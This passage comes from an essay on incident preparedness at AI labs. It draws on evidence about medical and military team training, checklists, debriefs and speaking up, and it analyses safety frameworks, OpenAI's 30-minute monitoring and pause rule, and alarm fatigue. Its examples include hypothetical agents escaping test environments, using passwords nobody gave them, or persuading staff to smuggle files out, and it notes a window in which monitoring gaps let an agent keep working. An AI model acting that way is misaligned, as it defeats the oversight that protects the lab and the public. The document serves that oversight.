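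In closed-loop communication, the receiver repeats a message back and the sender confirms or corrects it. Hospitals use it mainly for instructions such as drug doses, but it would also work for bad news. Suppose a researcher tells an executive, "We can't rule out that the model is hiding what it does." If the executive repeats this as "so you found no sign of hiding", the researcher can correct them. Without the repetition, both would think they agreed.

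In training, people also learn to call for help before they are sure they need it. A safety team might hesitate to wake a chief executive over a result that could be a bug, so leaders should say beforehand that they would rather have a few false alarms than a late warning.

Researchers have paid less attention to training team leaders. *Team leader communication in ad hoc teams*, a review of emergency teams put together at short notice, includes five studies that used some form of team training, but none that trained leaders specifically.

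### Passing on information before anyone asks

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty tested similar habits in a military setting as part of the US Navy's research on decision making under stress. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), they argued that good teams communicate differently as the workload rises. Team members can ask each other for information when things are quiet, but those requests take too much time in a busy period, so they anticipate what the others need and send it unprompted.

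Entin and Serfaty taught teams to recognise the signs of rising stress and switch to this way of working. In one version of the training, leaders also learned to give short, regular updates on the situation and their priorities, so that everyone else could work out what they would need to know. The teams then defended a ship against simulated air attacks. The trained teams improved and outperformed a comparison group.

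The experiment involved only a few teams, whose members had clear roles and knew roughly what information each role required. But a safety researcher may not know which details a chief executive needs to decide whether to call a government. The executive can tell staff in advance what they should report, such as what the model can still reach and what would change the team's mind. The team could then send those answers after a real alert without waiting for a meeting.

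### From satisfied trainees to surviving patients

People who run courses often judge them at four levels, which the American management scholar Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959: whether trainees liked the course, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether results improve. Each level matters more than the one before but is harder to measure.

*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook et al., 2011) combined 609 studies of simulation in medicine. The effect sizes in this table compare simulation training with no training. The last column lists what a lab could measure.

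| Level | Effect in medicine | Possible measure at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Not a useful guide | Staff say the exercise was worthwhile |
| Learning (knowledge and skill) | 1.1 to 1.2 | In a new simulation, the team finds the crucial log entry and reports it |
| Behaviour at work | About 0.8 | Staff report real alerts sooner, with the doubts included |
| Results | 0.5 for patients | Fewer or less harmful incidents |

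These effects are large partly because almost any training is better than none. Many of the studies also taught individuals a procedure, such as inserting a tube, which is easier to learn and to score than telling a superior bad news. Favorable reactions from trainees don't guarantee that the training worked. The emergency doctors in Chicago praised their lecture on coping skills but were no calmer afterwards than doctors who hadn't attended it.

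The evidence on teams is thinner. *Pediatric emergency simulation training strengthens team performance and learner confidence* (Dawson and Gipsman, 2022) summarises a review of 79 programmes for teams that treat children, only 18 of which had a comparison group. *Reliability of the Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scale (BARS) for assessing non-technical skills* cites studies in which doctors' teamwork and communication improved after training, but also one in which lectures made no difference and another in which a single simulation session added nothing.

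*Low-Cost "Telesimulation" Training Improves Real Patient Pediatric Shock Outcomes in India* reports that hospital teams completed more of the urgent steps in treating children in shock after simulation training by video call. During the pandemic, 76 staff took part in 40 sessions, and trained observers recorded how staff treated 332 real patients before, during and after the programme. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes at the hospital over those nine months could have contributed. But it suggests that people can practise communication by video call, without an expensive simulator, which is useful for a lab whose leaders are often in different cities.

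### Team training and deaths in surgery

The best-known evidence that team training saves lives comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Julia Neily and colleagues reported it in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010). After about two months of preparation, surgical staff at each hospital spent a day learning to work as a team and to challenge one another when they saw a risk. They then began holding briefings before operations and debriefs afterwards, both guided by checklists, and received phone coaching every quarter for a year.

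Neily and colleagues compared 74 hospitals that had joined the programme with 34 that had not yet joined, using a sample of 182,409 operations.

| | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | At the end | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 trained hospitals | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| 34 hospitals not yet trained | 15 | 14 | 7% |

After matching similar hospitals, they calculated that mortality had fallen about 50% more in the trained group than in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 107% more. Deaths in the trained hospitals fell by 18%, so *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, is wrong to describe the result as a reduction in mortality of almost 50%.

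The hospitals were not randomly assigned to training, and the trained ones started with a higher death rate. Unusually high rates tend to fall without any intervention, because they are often partly due to bad luck. Both groups ended at 14 deaths per 1,000, as one would expect if the trained hospitals had just caught up. But each additional quarter in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. That counts in favour of the training, though hospitals that stayed longer also had more time to improve in other ways. Even if the programme did save lives, the study can't show whether the training day, the checklists, the debriefs or the coaching was responsible.

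Two other studies in the systematic review give further reason for caution. In one by Forse and colleagues, mortality fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months of team training, but a year later it had risen to 1.5%. In a randomised trial by Duclos and colleagues, deaths fell in hospitals with and without the training, with no significant difference between them. The ratio between the two changes was 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 1.72, so the trial is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The review attributes the lack of a difference to weaknesses in the trial's methods, which may be right, but the non-randomised studies have weaknesses too.

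A lab will have even more trouble measuring results, since it may have only one or two serious incidents a year. It would learn more from tracking behaviour, such as how many hours pass before a researcher's first written concern is read by someone with the authority to act on it.

### Why a debrief works

After an event, people may forget what they expected to happen, never find out what a colleague was seeing, or explain away a mistake. A debrief makes them compare their accounts while the event is fresh and agree on what to change. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in a 2013 meta-analysis, counted a discussion as a debrief only if it met four conditions:

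- Participants work out lessons for themselves and don't just receive feedback.
- The purpose is to learn, not to judge anyone's performance.
- The discussion covers a specific event.
- It draws on more than one source, such as several team members or a recording.

The second condition is particularly important for a team with bad news to deliver. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals in which people who feared punishment became defensive and shared less. If executives use an exercise to decide whom to promote, staff will quickly learn to hide that they didn't understand a result.

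Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, with a total of 2,136 people or teams, and found that debriefs improved performance by d = 0.67. They describe this as a 25% improvement, a figure that others have repeated, including Muñoz (2022). It means that an average performer would move from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group, not that debriefed teams make a quarter fewer errors.

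Keiser and Arthur's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021) covered more research (61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals) and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, explains what made debriefs more effective in that analysis. The two meta-analyses differ on several details.

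| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effect (d) | 0.67, or 0.54 without three extreme studies | 0.79 |
| Who should lead | A facilitator (0.75, against 0.25 without one) | Teams do better leading themselves, individuals with an expert |
| Video or other records | Made little difference | Helped, especially for teams |
| A fixed structure | Probably helps | Didn't matter |
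| Length | No clear relationship | Over 20 minutes helped individuals more than teams |

The earlier analysis had only two samples without a facilitator, so it is a poor reason to reject the later finding about who should lead a debrief. A safety team could therefore run its own debriefs without waiting for a specialist. The lab may as well use the logs and messages it already has, since they cost nothing and people can misremember events, as crew members on the Vincennes did.

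Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also reported a very large effect of 1.20 when a whole team took part, the discussion was about the team, and researchers measured the team's performance. The effect fell to 0.55 without the extreme studies. When researchers measured individuals after the same kind of debrief, the effect was 0.41. It still makes sense for a lab to debrief researchers and executives together to improve communication between them, but it shouldn't expect an effect of 1.20.

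The average debrief in the studies took only 18 minutes, which is short for an effect of this size. The true effect may be smaller, because many studies did not assign people at random and the effect was 1.07 with subjective ratings but only 0.58 with objective measures. Just six of the 46 samples came from real work rather than simulations, although their average effect was similar (0.56). Muñoz cites a separate review of critical care in which 16 of 22 studies of technical performance favoured debriefs.

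*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), suggests how to run a debrief. The leader recaps the key events and asks what went well and what the team could improve, without blaming anyone. They finish by summarising the lessons and setting goals. After an exercise about a capability jump, a lab could check how well the message got through by also asking what the first person to see the problem believed, and what the chief executive believed an hour later.

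Junior staff may not answer honestly in a debrief in front of the chief executive. *Effect of combined individual–collective debriefing of participants in interprofessional simulation courses* (Houzé-Cerfon, Boet and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary group debriefs with a format that combined individual and group debriefing. Teams performed about equally well overall, but the combined format scored higher on leadership and psychological safety, which is people's belief that they can speak openly without being humiliated or punished. A lab could easily try spending a few minutes with each person in private before the group meets.

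### Top Gun

The most famous argument for realistic practice followed by frank debriefs is the US Navy's Fighter Weapons School, better known as Top Gun. Early in the Vietnam War, Navy pilots shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. The Navy thought this was poor and opened the school in 1969. Instructors flew as the enemy, using aircraft and tactics like those of North Vietnamese pilots, then reviewed each fight in detail. Graduates returned to their squadrons to teach others.

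| Aircraft shot down per aircraft lost | 1965–68 | 1970–73 |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| US Air Force | About 2.3 | 2.0 |

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used these ratios in *Training Superiority and Training Surprise* (2001) to argue that training can transform performance in war. The Air Force, a rough comparison group, fought in the same war without such a school, and its ratio hardly changed.

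But during the same years, the Navy also improved its missiles and how crews maintained them, and controllers on ships got better at warning pilots about approaching fighters. The two services also flew different missions, often against different types of enemy aircraft. There was little air combat between late 1968 and early 1972, so the later ratio depends on a few losses. If the Navy had 25 victories and two losses, for instance, two more losses would have cut its ratio from 12.5 to about 6. Top Gun probably helped, but we can't tell from the ratios how much.

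In most exercises, the people playing senior leaders are polite and easily persuaded. A lab could instead give the role of an executive to a skilled opponent who knows the company well and argues that the test is flawed, that a competitor is about to launch, and that the safety team raised a false alarm last spring. A researcher who has answered those objections once may be less likely to back down when a real executive raises them. The real executives should also take a turn playing the researcher.

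### Rehearsing in the mind

Full simulations take time to organise, but anyone can rehearse in their head. *Surgical cognitive simulation improves real-world surgical performance* (Cragg, Mushtaq and colleagues, 2021) tested a form of mental rehearsal for surgeons. Trainees learned to set goals, follow a routine before operating, manage distracting thoughts and imagine the procedure using several senses. The organisers advised them to rehearse for about 20 minutes on the day before an operation. A randomly chosen comparison group got no such training.

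The trained group and the comparison group both removed gallbladders from pig specimens before the training and again four months later, and expert surgeons scored videos of the procedures. The trained group became 16 minutes faster, while the comparison group became one minute faster. The trained group's overall score rose by 1.7 points out of 10, compared with 0.4 for the other group, and it improved more on 11 of 16 specific skills.

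Those are striking results for a free technique, but the study is too small to settle much. Technical problems with the recordings left only 14 of the 21 trainees to analyse. The trained group had performed far fewer of these operations themselves (3 on average, against 14), so it may have had more room to improve. Another table gives much smaller differences between the groups, with every confidence interval including zero, and the paper doesn't explain how these fit with the main results. The title's "real-world" claim rests on trainees' own opinions of how they did in the operating theatre. They rated their improvement lowest for teamwork and fairly low for decision making.

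*Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance?* (1994), a broader meta-analysis by James Driskell, Carolyn Copper and Aidan Moran, found that mental practice helped, though less than physical practice, and that it helped more with tasks that have a large mental component. The benefit fell by about half within two weeks. So a researcher who has to brief the chief executive tomorrow should spend 20 minutes tonight imagining the conversation, including the first sentence and the likely interruptions. Imagining in January how to handle an alert in June would be nearly useless.

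Mental rehearsal is best as a supplement to real practice, because imagining a conversation can't reveal how the other person will react. The stress inoculation studies also suggested that acting out a situation improves performance more than imagining it.

### How fast skills fade

Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined studies of how skills decline without practice in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998). Within a day of training, the loss was tiny (d = −0.1). After more than a year without practice, it was −1.4, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. Skill at mental tasks faded faster than skill at physical ones. This is a problem for a lab because interpreting an ambiguous alert is almost entirely mental and real alerts are rare.

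How often people should practise depends on the skill. *GENESISS 2*, a review of simulations held in people's normal workplace, includes a comparison of resuscitation practice every two, three and six months. The researchers concluded that short sessions every three months helped staff start chest compressions and use a defibrillator promptly. In Forse's study of surgical teams, part of the benefit disappeared within about a year.

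The Poitiers trial randomly assigned six of its 12 teams to nine simulation sessions over a year and the other six to three. *Stress response in the daily lives of simulation repeaters* (Ghazali, Breque and colleagues, 2019) reports how this affected stress but not team performance, so its results can't show that nine sessions make a team better than three do.

People's hearts reacted as strongly to the simulations at the end of the year as at the beginning, however often they had practised. The groups differed only in measurements over the 24 hours around a session. On a measure based on heart rate variability, the group with three sessions seemed more stressed at the later ones, day and night. Ghazali and colleagues concluded that frequent practice made simulations intrude less on people's daily lives.

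Their figures support a more modest claim. The daytime measure hardly changed in the group with nine sessions (4.70 to 4.55), and the groups differed mainly because it increased in the other group (4.89 to 5.64). The measure is an imperfect guide to stress and varied widely between people. Distress, measured by questionnaire a week after each session, did fall in the group that practised more often. Nobody in either group developed post-traumatic stress disorder, which should reassure labs worried about upsetting staff, although about a quarter of the questionnaires went unanswered in the second half of the year.

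A lab should run short drills separately from full simulations. Duty officers and the people they report to could spend 20 minutes every three months passing on one difficult finding and repeating it back. Executives might join a full simulation twice a year. Neither interval comes from a study of AI labs, so the lab should test people just before each drill or simulation and practise more often if they have forgotten too much.

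### Speaking up to people in charge

All of this depends on junior staff being willing to tell senior people things they don't want to hear. Trainers often teach them a script, such as the two-challenge rule from aviation. Someone whose concern gets no satisfactory answer raises it again and, if that fails, takes it to somebody else or acts on it. May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught the rule to 40 trainee anaesthetists (*Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, 2009). After a simulation and a debrief, the trainees were better at challenging senior doctors in a second simulation. But the study had no comparison group, and the trainees had just learned what the instructors wanted to see.

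*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports a more rigorous test, in which Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take part in a simulated operation either before or after a workshop on speaking up. Those who had already attended the workshop were no more likely to speak up when a colleague did something questionable. In the debriefs, participants said they had held back because they were unsure there was a problem, respected the other person's experience or feared the consequences, and teaching people what to say does little to address any of these reasons.

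Changing the senior person's behaviour looks more promising. *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar et al., 2014) tested this with 55 medical students who assisted a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students, chosen at random, to voice their opinions and discouraged the others, then began to make a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. The students hardly knew the surgeon and had little to lose, so encouragement might make less difference to a researcher whose career the chief executive controls. The study also compared encouragement with active discouragement, so it overstates how much a neutral leader would gain by encouraging people to speak up.

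A lab should therefore spend at least as much effort training executives to invite bad news as training researchers to deliver it. Executives could practise asking the most junior person in the meeting first, waiting for a full answer, and thanking people for alerts that turn out to be harmless. They should also tell staff that "I'm not sure, but this looks wrong" is a good enough reason to interrupt, since uncertainty was one of the reasons the anaesthetists in Raemer's study stayed quiet.

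Organisers can test whether junior staff will correct an executive by planting an error in the summary the executive reads out during a simulation, and making sure that one junior participant has seen the log that contradicts it. If nobody corrects the executive, the debrief should begin with what the executive did that made staying silent seem safer.

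## Checklists, triggers and decision rights fixed in advance

Junior staff often keep quiet because they aren't sure there is a problem. A rule agreed beforehand can spare them an argument with someone senior. If leaders have already decided that staff must pause any agent that contacts an unapproved internet address, a researcher who sees this happen only has to point to the log. Leaders could make that decision when nothing is urgent, after hearing from people who disagreed and without knowing whose project it would delay.

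Deciding beforehand also leaves people with less to keep in mind. This helps because stress does the most harm to tasks that rely heavily on working memory, such as when an on-call lead has to remember eight steps, put them in order and work out whom to call. With the steps written on a card, the lead can concentrate on interpreting the alert, which can't be scripted in advance.

### Crisis checklists

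Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding are common in large hospitals, but an individual surgeon or anaesthetist may rarely see either. Serious alerts would be similarly rare for any one duty officer. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-theatre teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated crises. Each team used checklists in a randomly chosen half of its crises and worked from memory in the other half.

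Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had checklists. Every team did better with the checklists. After adjusting for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for learning and fatigue, Arriaga and colleagues estimated that the checklists cut the risk of missing a step by 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%).

*Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues, 2021) found an even larger effect among teams tested during their shifts in four emergency departments. In 76 simulated crises, the median team carried out 39% of the necessary treatments without a checklist and 86% with one on a screen everybody could see. Teams with experienced senior doctors and nurses benefited as much as the others, so a lab shouldn't reserve checklists for its newest staff.

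These trials counted completed steps in simulations, and the organisers had written a checklist for each crisis. In a real emergency, the team has to work out which checklist applies, and there may not be one. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* covered 80 teams of less experienced doctors and 240 simulated emergencies. Access to checklists and similar aids reduced missed steps by only 9 percentage points, and teams picked the wrong aid 4% of the time.

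Another trial found almost no benefit from checklists. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) describes 100 simulations at 22 primary care centres in Sweden, some with checklist posters on the wall. Teams with the posters were no more likely to carry out the treatments, and they were faster at only one of ten. The staff mostly knew what to do but couldn't work their own equipment. They misused an adrenaline injector in 28 of 37 attempts, usually by leaving the cap on or holding it upside down. Even so, 90% of those who had used the checklists said they would use them in a real emergency.

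At a lab, the equivalent of the injector cap might be a stop command that needs a permission the on-call lead doesn't have. The lead should try every line of the checklist on the real tools. In the Swedish trial, teams took 186 seconds to give oxygen in the first simulation. They then got feedback and could practise with their equipment, and in the second simulation they took 96 seconds. The second scenario was a different emergency, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

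### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, ties an action to a specific cue, in the form "If X happens, I will do Y." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) found that such plans helped people achieve their goals (d = 0.65), based on 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants. The average person with a plan did better than about 74% of those without one. A later analysis of 642 tests found effects between d = 0.27 and d = 0.66, depending on the outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and cared about the goal.

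The usual explanation is that the plan creates a strong mental link between the cue and the response, so people act when the cue appears without weighing up the decision again. This only works if they can recognise the cue. With a plan like "If the model seems dangerous, we will respond appropriately", people still have to decide on the night of the alert what counts as dangerous and what to do about it. They have much less to decide if the plan is "If an agent uses a password that nobody gave it, I will freeze its session and then ring the security lead".

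Much of this research concerns personal goals, such as drinking less, where people know what they should do but fail to do it. A duty officer who hesitates to wake an executive has the same sort of problem. A plan to act won't resolve a leadership team's disagreement about what a test result means, but people can also plan to deliberate. In *Planning to Deliberate Thoroughly* (2017), Johannes Doerflinger and colleagues reported that if-then plans to deliberate made people adjust their decisions more when new information became available. For instance, a lab's leaders could agree that if a new result arrives after they make a decision, they will ask whether they would still make it.

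### Incident command

While checklists and if-then plans guide individual actions, the incident command system divides responsibilities within a group. A task force of firefighting agencies developed it after disastrous California wildfires in the 1970s, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. A single incident commander sets the goals. Others take charge of operations, planning, logistics and finance, and each person reports to only one boss. Everyone uses the same terms, and the structure can grow or shrink with the incident. Usually the first qualified person on the scene takes command and formally hands it over if someone more senior arrives.

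After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government required emergency agencies to use the Incident Command System. Jensen and Waugh (2014) reviewed the research in *The United States' Experience with the Incident Command System* and found little evidence that agencies consistently use the system as designed, or that it solves the common problems of disaster response.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examines the system's use in nine disasters and concludes that it works best when the people involved already belong to a community and the demands are routine for them. A capability jump is not routine, and if the lab has to work with government agencies and outside testers, the people involved may not already belong to a community. The system is probably more useful for the parts of the response that a lab can make routine,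 such as calling people in, keeping a log and giving regular briefings.

A recent hospital study suggests which parts of incident command to copy. For *Operational enablers and barriers in hospital incident command*, Ries, von der Forst and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 staff of Heidelberg University Hospital who had talked through a simulated crisis as its command team. Participants found it helpful to separate roles clearly, to gather information, organise it and then decide, and to make quick "80% decisions" that were good enough to act on. Unclear roles and weak priorities hindered them. Ries and colleagues wrote that these practices substantially improved performance, but they had no comparison group and relied mainly on participants' accounts, so the practices are only sensible suggestions.

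For a lab, the most valuable rule is probably that one named person is in command at any moment. Without it, the heads of safety, security and research might all join a call and each assume that another is deciding.

### Frontier safety frameworks as triggers

A trigger is an observation, agreed in advance, that starts a set response. Frontier safety frameworks are the largest triggers labs have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. In December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Labs have since weakened some of these pledges.

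A table in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to "halt further development" of a model that crossed the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This requirement is stricter than the framework's main text and close to Forlini's description of the commitment.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares such frameworks with China's emergency management system, which has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The core of the frameworks fits the first two phases. The paper likens them to fire-resistant building codes more than to fire escapes. A lab could follow its framework fully and still have no plan for the first hour after a surprising result.

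Some laws also set reporting deadlines. As Zhang and colleagues describe, California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines start with an incident, so an alarming test score probably wouldn't start them.

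A threshold is a good trigger only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer, so that testing would provide a warning while a model was still well short of a threshold. In 2024 the company admitted that in one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict one. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but that reasoning doesn't hold in a capability jump.

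One solution is to act even when an evaluation is inconclusive. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that the company had also begun to assume that its new models could pose a "high" risk. Anthropic instead tied its response to something easier to observe. It promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the research threshold.

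Triggers like these are dependable but not very selective. Almost every new flagship model will be clearly more capable than an old one, so Anthropic's trigger will keep going off. That is acceptable if the response is to write a report, but a lab couldn't halt development each time. Responses set off by weaker evidence therefore have to be less disruptive.

Companies can also change a trigger once a model reaches it. In August 2026, while Astra's tests were still under way, OpenAI was preparing to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to, since the July attack had exposed risks in training that the old version did not handle well. But a rule is less binding if the people it restrains can revise it as soon as it applies, so a lab could require that any loosening take effect only for the next model.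 Leaders can also do more than their rules require. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI described the most specific public trigger for the minutes clock on 18 August 2026. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small chunk of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

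If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous top model. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

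The rule's main strength is that whoever wants to continue has to show that nothing is wrong, whereas without it a tired researcher would have to convince colleagues that something was. People can't keep the activity running just by disagreeing, because the rule requires a pause if they still disagree after half an hour.

It also has gaps. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an agent could continue for about an hour before anyone has to stop it. That is a long time when the agent can end every evaluation job at a company. The announcement also doesn't name one person who makes the final decision or define what counts as conclusive. Three teams that receive the same alert could each wait for the others to act, which is the problem incident command is meant to prevent.

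### When to pause by default

Whether a lab should pause while it is still unsure depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that the problem is real, C the cost of a needless pause, and L the loss that a justified pause avoids, after subtracting the cost of the pause itself. A lab that pauses has made a mistake only if there was no problem, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C. A lab that carries on has made a mistake only if the problem was real, and the expected cost is p × L. Pausing is better when

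p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* derives the threshold for treatment from the value of treating and of not treating, both for patients who have the disease and for those who don't. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%.

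For an example with invented numbers, suppose an alert suggests that an agent is trying to get out of its test environment. Pausing the whole evaluation run for a few hours would waste $50,000 of computing and staff time. If the agent really is escaping, a pause would avoid a loss of $2 million. The threshold is

50,000 ÷ (50,000 + 2,000,000) ≈ 2.4%

If the on-call lead thinks there is a 5% chance that the alert is real, they should pause, even though the pause will probably turn out to be unnecessary. Carrying on has an expected cost of $100,000 (a 5% chance of losing $2 million), while pausing has an expected cost of $47,500 (a 95% chance of losing $50,000).

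People don't follow the formula closely when they decide for themselves. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. As the formula predicts, fewer chose to treat as the benefits shrank relative to the harms. But a model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret explained their choices better than calculation alone. This was despite instructions that told participants the threshold for the first case.

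Regret could easily distort a duty officer's decision. Colleagues will complain the next morning if the officer pauses a run for nothing, while the damage from letting a real problem continue may come to light weeks later or never be traced to the officer. Leaders can spare the officer that worry by working out a rough threshold beforehand and writing it into the checklist.

The formula is less helpful for the largest decisions. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If pausing a flagship model costs $50 million and avoids a loss of $100 billion, the threshold is about 0.05%. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely from a few odd test results, and a cautious lab might pause every new model.

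However, L includes only the loss that pausing would avoid. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, pausing may avoid very little. People who disagree about whether to pause often disagree about L, and it helps to find that out. The probability and the loss may also rise together, since a more capable model is more likely to escape and more harmful if it does.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

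To use the formula, the on-call lead needs to know how often alerts are real, which depends heavily on how often the monitor flags harmless activity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitor watches 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is a real violation, and catches 90% of violations. As before, pausing costs $50,000 and a justified pause avoids a loss of $2 million.

| | Monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions | Monitor flags 0.1% of harmless sessions |
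|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | About 100 | About 10 |
| Real violations flagged a day (average) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| Daily cost of needless pauses | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Daily loss avoided | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| Pause at every alert (threshold 2.4%)? | No | Yes |

The lab with the worse monitor can keep its monitor and still make pausing worthwhile, for example by checking alerts before pausing, as OpenAI does. If reviewers clear 95 of the 100 false alarms within half an hour and never clear a real one, the chance that a remaining alert is real rises to about 15%, well above the threshold. This assumes the agent does no serious damage while they check.

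The other way is to make the pause cheaper. If staff can freeze one session for $500 instead of stopping the whole run, the threshold falls to about 0.025%, and they should pause at every alert. A lab can be much more cautious if it builds a way to stop a single agent and resume it where it left off. This also avoids the half-hour in which a real intruder keeps working.

These sums hold only if people respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first, and hospital staff don't seem to. Bedside monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). They found that fewer than 1% of alarms required action and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond.

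An earlier video study by the same group covered 36 nurses and 5,070 alarms. The more unnecessary alarms a patient's monitor had given in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. Alarm fatigue, in which people stop reacting to alarms because so many have been false, could explain this. But the nurses may also have been busier at those times, or may have reasonably concluded that a patient whose monitor kept going off was fine. The formula would support a similar conclusion, because an alarm that is nearly always false is weak evidence of a problem.

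Alarm fatigue can make a more sensitive monitor stop fewer violations. For example, one monitor might detect 90% of violations but give so many false alarms that staff act on only half of its real alerts, so it stops 45% of violations. A monitor that detects only 70% would stop about 67% if staff trusted it and acted on 95% of its real alerts. A lab should therefore track how many alerts staff dismiss and how quickly, as well as how many violations the monitor detects. It could also send harmless test alerts at random times to check whether staff still open the log.

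### When the rule doesn't fit

The main objection to fixed rules is that people can only plan for what they imagine, and a capability jump is by definition something they didn't plan for. A lab might have an excellent checklist for an agent that tries to reach the internet, and then face one that persuades an employee to carry a file out for it. Staff may even do harm by following a rule to stop an agent, since stopping one that is halfway through repairing a security system could leave the system open to attack.

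A checklist may also stop people from looking further. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* cites studies in which checklists and similar tools distracted medical teams, or led them to fixate on one explanation and overlook what was in front of them. Staw and colleagues saw a similar danger in organisations under threat.

The best reply is that a rule can give people time to plan without deciding the outcome. The fire chiefs at the oil pumping station made progress only after they stopped to plan on the third day. A rule that made them stop on the first evening would have helped, even if its author had known nothing about burning oil tanks. Similarly, "freeze the session, save the logs and call these two people" is a reasonable start to almost any incident, and it doesn't require anyone to decide what the model was doing.

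It also helps to base some triggers on the lack of an explanation instead of a particular danger. The rule "pause if nobody can explain this within 30 minutes" covers surprises that a list of forbidden actions would miss. OpenAI's rule partly works this way, but it applies only after the monitor flags the activity. A lab could also let any employee who sees something they can't explain start the same 30-minute countdown.

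This reply is weaker where an action could cause harm or is hard to reverse. Stopping a model that customers use to defend their networks may expose them to attack, and a public warning can't be withdrawn. For those decisions, the rule should only require people to meet by a set time and review specified evidence. Checklists for decisions that must be made within minutes should also list the few systems that staff must not stop without calling someone first.

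### Who may stop, and who may restart

Decision rights are written rules on who may decide what, and who may stop an activity without asking permission. The formula can help in assigning them. Needlessly pausing one agent does little harm, so anyone who sees a problem should be able to order a pause. The delay from having to find a manager first could easily do more harm than a needless pause. Pausing a flagship training run is far more disruptive, so it makes sense to give that power to only a few people, as long as one of them is always on call.

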